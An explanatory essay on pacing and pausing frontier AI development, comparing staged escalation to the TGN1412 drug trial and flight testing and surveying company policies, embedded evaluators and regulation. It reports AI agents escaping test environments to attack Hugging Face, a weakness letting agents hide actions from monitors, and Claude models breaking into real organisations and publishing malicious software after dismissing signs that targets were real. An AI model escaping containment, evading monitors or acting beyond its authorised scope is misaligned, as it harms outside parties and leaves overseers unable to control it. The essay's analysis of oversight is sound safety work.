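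Staged release is still useful, since it keeps the most dangerous abilities away from most people and gives trusted users time to find weaknesses. But a first stage without incidents is poor evidence that the model is safe for everyone. Developers need to have experts try to get round the safeguards before they add more users. A few days between stages also leaves little time to notice problems that develop slowly.

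### Waiting for harm that nobody has noticed

Some harms from AI happen immediately but stay hidden. In June 2026 there was unauthorised access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of it until August, between 32 and 91 days later depending on the exact dates.

An AI developer therefore has to wait long enough for people to find evidence and connect it to a particular system. Better monitoring can shorten this delay, though not the time a drug reaction takes to appear. But an agent that works on outside websites may leave most of the evidence on computers the developer can't inspect.

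Anthropic introduced its own waiting period on 30 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) to improve the capabilities of later models. It may lengthen the period over time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such speed limits among five principles for a future law. Amodei recommends starting with 60 to 90 days, and according to Diario TI, the model could do safety work during that time.

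The wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, and even two weeks does that to some extent. Two weeks is much less useful for detecting hidden harm. If a problem takes 60 days to come to light, a company that waits 14 days will have used the model to build later ones for 46 days before learning of it. A 60-day wait would just cover that delay, and a 90-day wait would cover nearly the whole possible range in the Medicare case.

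One incident is not enough to set the length of a wait, and Amodei's proposal concerns a different danger from unauthorised access to a website. Developers could make a better estimate by recording when every serious incident happened and when they discovered it. With enough records, they could choose a wait that would have covered, say, nine out of ten past delays in discovery. The records would omit incidents that nobody has discovered yet, so the estimate would probably be too short.

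## Who decides whether an AI developer takes the next step

Anthropic chose the length of its 14-day wait and can shorten it without asking anyone. AI developers also make most decisions about what to train and release on their own. Outsiders can criticise, sue or fine a developer, but they can rarely stop it from taking the next step.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards for each dangerous model. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards, but OpenAI's top executives make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so a finding of Critical can hold up training.

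Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's own governance bodies also decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release.

At Anthropic, staff write a risk report covering the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may train or release. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission.

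The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves if marginal risk is a major factor in the decision. Marginal risk is the risk that a company's models add to what other companies' models already create. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% with Anthropic's models and 4.5% without them, the marginal risk is half a percentage point. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even while the company goes ahead.

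Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must get a public review if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then the executives have approved the report, so the review may appear more than a month after the decision. The Trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

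Anthropic announced in November that its overall rate of progress had met this threshold. But the rule about reviews refers to individual models, so it is unclear which reports now need a review.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the 2025 version of the promise, if the safeguards a model needed were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If it could not do that, it had to stop.

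Anthropic dropped the promise because it thought a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It said that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's argument depends on how much a pause changes what competitors do. Suppose four developers each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe. The total risk is 7.8%, and it falls to 5.9% if one of them stops. The pause raises the total risk only if it pushes the risk from each of the other three above about 2.7%. If the developer that stops was much safer than the others, with a risk of 0.5%, that threshold falls to about 2.2%. The argument is therefore strongest for a very careful company considering a long pause. It is much weaker for a pause of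 a few weeks, which gives competitors little time to become more dangerous.

If a model passes the threshold for automated AI research, the current policy still commits Anthropic to delay when it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause at any time, but it would have that freedom without the policy.

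Two companies with conditional promises can also use each other as an excuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If each company believes the other is about to go ahead, both can keep to their policies and neither will stop.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies couldn't build AI safely.

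In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong, or why it would then stop. He also thinks Anthropic encourages others to race when it tries to raise the field's standards by leading it. He would like Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part. The answer would distinguish a worry about competitors, which an agreement could solve, from a belief that pausing is a mistake in any case.

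### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that should have been isolated. Hundreds of AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

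This and other incidents led to several pauses:

| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Stronger research environments, as judged by OpenAI |
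| Anthropic, summer | Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's own judgement |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model had reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, tighter network limits, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
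| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | Its public release, planned for October | Shelved | |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Enough progress on safety and security |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the attack, which had already caused harm, and to early evidence about Astra, a model still in development. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so this early warning gave the company a reason to slow down before it had finished testing the model.

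OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them by trying to break them. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

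The largest run restarted on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped again.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this second pause ended on 1 October, when training resumed. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. In a public statement printed in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

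Some of those weaknesses probably already existed on 28 August, when OpenAI judged its environments safe enough to restart. A company that decides both when to stop and when its repairs are good enough can repeat an error in judgment. The public learned of the October restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time.

A day earlier, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

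Anthropic's delay in November is unusual because it did not follow an incident. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay is closer to a flight tester's planned "stop and consider" point than to an emergency halt, although Anthropic has not tied the restart to a measurement outsiders could check.

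### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts used to test models mainly shortly before release, when they were finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things that testing the model doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company and can examine these things while development continues.

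In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six researchers received company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

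Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. The consulting company Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic when it became an evaluator, and Anthropic pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

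Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower, with four assessors that each have their own task. METR, for example, examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

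Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such rules may protect trade secrets, but they also discourage the kind of informal remarks that gave some of the best early warnings in the G650 programme.

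OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also says it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Even METR's position at Anthropic gives it no vote on the next training run. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only persuade the company or publish its findings. That may be enough to delay a step if METR finds and reports the problem beforehand and executives fear the publicity.

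### Safety cases

OpenAI has called for developers to make safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Requiring one reverses the usual burden of proof, because training stays on hold until the developer has shown that it can continue safely.

Suppose a developer wants to resume training agents that can hack. It might argue that an agent escapes from the training environment in only 1 run in 100, and that monitoring misses only 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in 2,000. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to avoid the monitoring. If escaping agents avoid it half the time, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in 200. A good reviewer would ask for tests in which agents attack both protections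 together, instead of accepting a separate success rate for each.

How strict a safety case is depends on who judges it. If the developer's own executives do, the main benefit is that they have to write down their reasons. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is adequate. If this had legal force, an outsider could stop a training run from starting or continuing. For now it is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all its industry recommendations on its own.

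### What governments can do

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal controls and independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a model. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded assessors.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have to notify the Commission when they know a model will pass a set amount of training compute, but they don't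 need its permission to train. The strongest powers concern models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to an incident like the one in July, which involved experimental models inside the company.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. Auditors compare what a company has done with a standard, so their findings can affect a later step only if someone acts on them. The value of an audit also depends on the standard. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for a Californian AI law separate from its own policy, and he worries that companies could satisfy an auditor with documents written for the audit.

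California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. A court order could restrict later training, but it would come only after harm had occurred and someone had sued.

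| Who | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Can refuse it | Can stop training or withdraw a model |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Must approve if marginal risk is a major part of the case | Learn of other decisions |
| Embedded evaluators | Can warn the company | Can publish, on terms that vary |
| Signatories' auditors under the White House accord | No legal power to block | Can assess the company's controls |
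| European Commission | Learns of large models, but does not license training | Can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines |
| Auditors in Illinois | Can influence later steps through their findings | Can report failures |
| A court in California | Could restrict later steps by order | Can impose penalties |
| An outside judge of safety cases, if a law created one | Could refuse it | Could require a new case after an incident |

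### Should developers keep the decision?

Developers can act fastest. OpenAI can halt its own training the same day it finds a problem, while California sued four months after the attack. Developers also know most about their systems and can see results that they can't safely publish. An official who had to approve every training run might delay harmless ones, or approve dangerous ones without understanding them. The 2026 record gives this view some support, because both companies stopped work that was very valuable to them without a regulator ordering them to.

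The argument from knowledge has limits, because a company can know more about a model than anyone else and still be wrong about what the model is doing. OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed.

Developers also have a large financial interest in continuing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and its market value has since been around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. If news of a delay lowered that by 1%, shareholders would lose $13 billion. Executives can resist such pressure. Anthropic, for example, announced its delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. But competition makes resistance harder, and Anthropic cited it as the reason for dropping its pledge. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

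The arguments from speed and knowledge apply mainly to stopping. A developer should be able to halt a run without waiting for a committee, much as a test pilot can end a test point alone. Restarting is less urgent, and the company's interest in the result is most likely to distort its judgement at that stage. It would therefore be sensible to require an independent reviewer's agreement before the run resumes, just as the pilot needs the control room's clearance for the next test point.

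Waiting for outside reviewers to verify repairs would make pauses considerably longer. METR and Redwood had still not verified OpenAI's repairs 32 days after the September pause began, so waiting for them would have nearly tripled its length. Reviewers with enough staff and access could work faster, but few organisations have the expertise, and several of those that do already work for the companies they would judge.

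## How far the lesson of TGN1412 carries over to AI

Most published comparisons between AI and medicine are about whether a government agency should have to approve a powerful model before its release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several such proposals, including one that emeritus professor Gary Marcus made to the US Congress in 2023. The White House briefly took up the idea in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, said companies should release new models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that followed in June is much weaker. It asks companies to share new models voluntarily with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive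 order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product (a molecule), can see whether a trial took place, and knows most of what might go wrong. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and can measure it. An AI model is harder to define, because other companies can retrain it or connect it to new software, and some of its possible harms have no precedent. Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests to solve some of these problems, and they don't conclude that approval is impossible.

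AI may lack good tests partly because it lacks a regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an argument by Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers, that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that 50 to 90% of the cost of developing a drug goes on safety and quality, compared with a few per cent for an AI model. The drug figure is generous, since it includes candidates that companies abandoned because they didn't work. The physician argues more convincingly that companies test a drug for particular patients and need new evidence before they can sell it for others, while AI developers release a model for almost any use. In *What is a phase 1 AI trial?*, Prasad, another doctor, mocks a study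 of a medical AI system for calling itself phase 1 even though it had no dose to escalate and patients were already using such systems.

O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, argued in Breaking Defense (2023) that AI developers could also learn from flight testing's long and often lethal history, although neural networks are less predictable than flight controls. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation recommended accident investigations that look for causes instead of assigning blame.

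Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI and the TGN1412 trial in particular, so the parallels below are new and no specialist has had a chance to criticise them.

### Tests that broke into real companies

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into another computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure how well its Claude models can hack. Another company, Irregular, provided some of the test environments, and the prompts told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online.

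After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

| Model | What it did | What happened when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | It continued in all four runs |
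| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Its reasoning dismissed the signs |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software registry to publish its package. The account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that worked. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

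The earliest break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had noticed nothing. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

Anthropic had run the models without the safeguards it adds before release, because it wanted to measure everything they could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. In this respect the test was more dangerous than the release it was meant to make safe, but the first step of an escalation should be the least dangerous.

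### What carries over

The monkeys tolerated TGN1412 because the cells that mattered most lacked its target, so no dose could have revealed the danger. A small AI model can mislead in the same way. If only a larger model has a certain ability, testers won't find that ability in the small one, however they write their prompts. Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers often study the internal workings of small models, and that it is still unclear how much their methods reveal about large ones. TeGenero could not test its drug in a human body without dosing a person, but an AI developer can test the large model itself before releasing it, as engineers shake the actual aircraft before its first flight.

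Sandboxes, the closed computer environments where developers test models, are a closer parallel to the monkeys. A sandbox contains only the situations its designers thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare such tests to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model can therefore pass every test in a sandbox and still do harm when it interacts with real people and networks.

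Anthropic made a simpler mistake, since its sandbox wasn't closed, but it resembles the one at Northwick Park, where the dose and the spacing both relied on one assumption about monkeys. Anthropic had left off the usual safeguards and did not watch the runs as they happened because it assumed the models couldn't reach anyone. That assumption was much easier to check. Nobody in 2006 knew that the monkey cells lacked CD28, but an engineer can find out in minutes whether a test machine can reach an outside website.

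In AI too, the size of a step depends on which quantity is measured. TeGenero's first dose looked tiny in milligrams but occupied about 90% of the receptors. In Anthropic's tests, the network connection did not change the model, the computation used to train it or the number of users, so by those measures there was no step. But the number of computers the model could reach went from a handful of simulated machines to the whole internet. A developer could increase that number deliberately by letting an agent reach one approved website, then ten, then a hundred, and reading the records between steps.

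At Northwick Park, staff were still dosing volunteers when the first man was due to develop symptoms. AI developers can make this mistake on a far larger scale, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In the case of the six bad runs among 141,006, running the copies one at a time would have helped only if someone had checked each result before starting the next. Spot checks would not have been enough either, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including a bad one, and testers would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

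Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, so a targeted search is much faster. An automatic alarm that halted all testing at the first connection to an outside computer would have been better still, because it would have served the purpose of a sentinel without delaying the other runs for days.

### Where AI differs from a drug

A dose-response curve plots a drug's dose against its effect, but nobody has settled what to put on either axis for a general-purpose AI model. TeGenero also had no human curve for TGN1412 when its first-in-human trial began, and such trials are a way to start drawing one. But the trial's doctors knew to check blood pressure, breathing and temperature, while AI testers have to decide what to look for as well as how much of it is dangerous.

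The physician suggests testing for misuse by counting the people who succeed, much as a drug trial counts side effects. In a typical test now, a team of 3 to 10 experts tries to get dangerous help from a model. If one team fails, the success rate among similar teams could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. If 3,000 independent teams all fail, that limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. At $1 million per team, testing 3,000 teams would cost $3 billion, roughly a hundred times as much as a large drug trial. Tests with amateurs are far cheaper, and an online game that challenges people to trick a model has recorded over a million sessions.

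Even 3,000 failed attempts to get past a model's safeguards would be less reassuring than 3,000 patients taking a drug without a bad reaction, because a team that does get past them can publish its method for everyone else to use, while one patient's allergic reaction doesn't make the next patient allergic. Testers should therefore treat a single success as a fault in the model, however rare successes are.

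A doctor knows the dose before giving it, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. This difference matters less if training exposes nobody to the model, because a model does nothing until someone runs it. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug on a shelf poses little risk, while thieves could copy a model's weights and use them. So before training, a developer would need security good enough for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce, even if it expects a weaker one.

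Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed. A drug dose affects only the volunteer who received it, but anyone can copy published weights or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The best answer is to publish weights last, after a long period in which the developer could still withdraw access. Before publishing, the developer could also retrain a copy for harmful purposes to see how dangerous others might make it.

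The people put at risk by AI testing have not volunteered. The men at Northwick Park were poorly informed, but they had agreed to take an experimental drug and could have refused. The three organisations in Anthropic's tests never had that choice. Flight testing is a better model here than medicine, because people on the ground haven't consented either, and test pilots protect them by flying over deserts and dry lakebeds. AI developers can protect outsiders in a similar way by testing on a sealed network, provided that someone checks that it is sealed.

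Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators have to guess how it would behave when unobserved.

### What AI testers can do that doctors can't

A developer can return a model to the same state and repeat a test with one thing changed. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were off limits. It could check this by running the same exercise hundreds of times with each version of the prompt, in an environment that really is closed. A drug team would need about 50 cohorts of six to get the 299 clean results that bring the upper limit on a risk below 1%. An AI developer might get 299 results overnight, although they would apply only to the situation tested.

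Repeated tests would also show whether newer models behave better. Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped when it found a real target, but that was a single run. A model that stops only half the time would have a 50% chance of producing the same result. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the three cases.

Developers can also get evidence of why a model acted as it did in a test. Anthropic's staff could read the models' written reasoning and see how each one responded to signs that its target was real. Such reasoning may leave out influences on a model's actions, but the doctors at Northwick Park had no comparable record of why the T cells were reacting.

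A developer can switch a model off between steps, so AI development doesn't need the long waits that drug researchers need for a substance to leave the body. But the effects of a model's actions can continue after it is switched off. Switching off Mythos 5 would not have deleted the malicious package it published, which stayed online for about an hour until the registry's own security system removed it.

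### Harm without warning

Going up in steps can give false comfort if the harm comes without warning, as flutter sometimes does. Suppose a developer plans ten steps and disaster is certain to begin at one of them, with each equally likely and no earlier sign. The chance of disaster at the first step is 10%. After five clean steps, it is 20% at the sixth because only five possibilities remain, though the team would probably feel safer than when it started.

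Forethought considers this problem for AI that speeds up AI research. It regards a tripling of the pace of software progress as very dangerous, and proposes that a developer pause when the pace has doubled unless strong protections are in place. But if progress accelerates suddenly, there may be little time between the doubling and the tripling. Forethought therefore also proposes using a test easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass it. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe in this respect if it can't complete five out of ten research tasks on its own.

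This resembles the MABEL approach because it sets the warning at the lowest level that might matter instead of just below the expected danger. It also has the same weakness as any starting dose. If the ten tasks are a poor guide to what speeds up research, a model could fail them and still be dangerous.

The objection is most serious for AI systems that could do irreversible harm to many people at once. At Northwick Park, waiting after dosing the first volunteer could have protected the other five. If the first failure of an AI system were a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to protect by waiting. Escalating step by step would still help to reveal dangers that grow gradually, but it couldn't justify taking a step on which a sudden danger might appear. To justify that step, the developer would need evidence that its safeguards would hold even if its prediction of the model's abilities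 were badly wrong.

### Delayed benefits

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the opposite complaint, that caution does harm. Doctors can use AI to spot rare diseases and engineers can use it to find weaknesses in software, and a delay denies them a better tool. The article also says models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a 30-day wait takes up 7 to 10% of a model's useful life. Clinical trials of a drug last about six or seven years according to the physician's figures, and an AI model put through trials of similar length would be obsolete long before they ended.

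In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation accepts that worries about hacking are legitimate but considers compulsory approval the wrong response. This is a strong objection to copying all of drug regulation but a weaker one to pausing for a few weeks between steps, because people can keep using the previous model in the meantime. They lose only the improvement from one model to the next, while a patient waiting for a first effective treatment may have nothing else. Developers can also release a model early for uses they have already tested and hold back only the others.

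Unclear rules can also cause delays. According to the Cato Institute, the White House used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, after the company decided to widen access to them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce and shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. Cato opposes FDA-style approval, which it expects to favour established companies and invite political interference. But it considers the FDA more predictable than the White House, because the agency has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. If AI developers knew in advance what evidence each step required, they could collect it during training and spend less time waiting afterwards.
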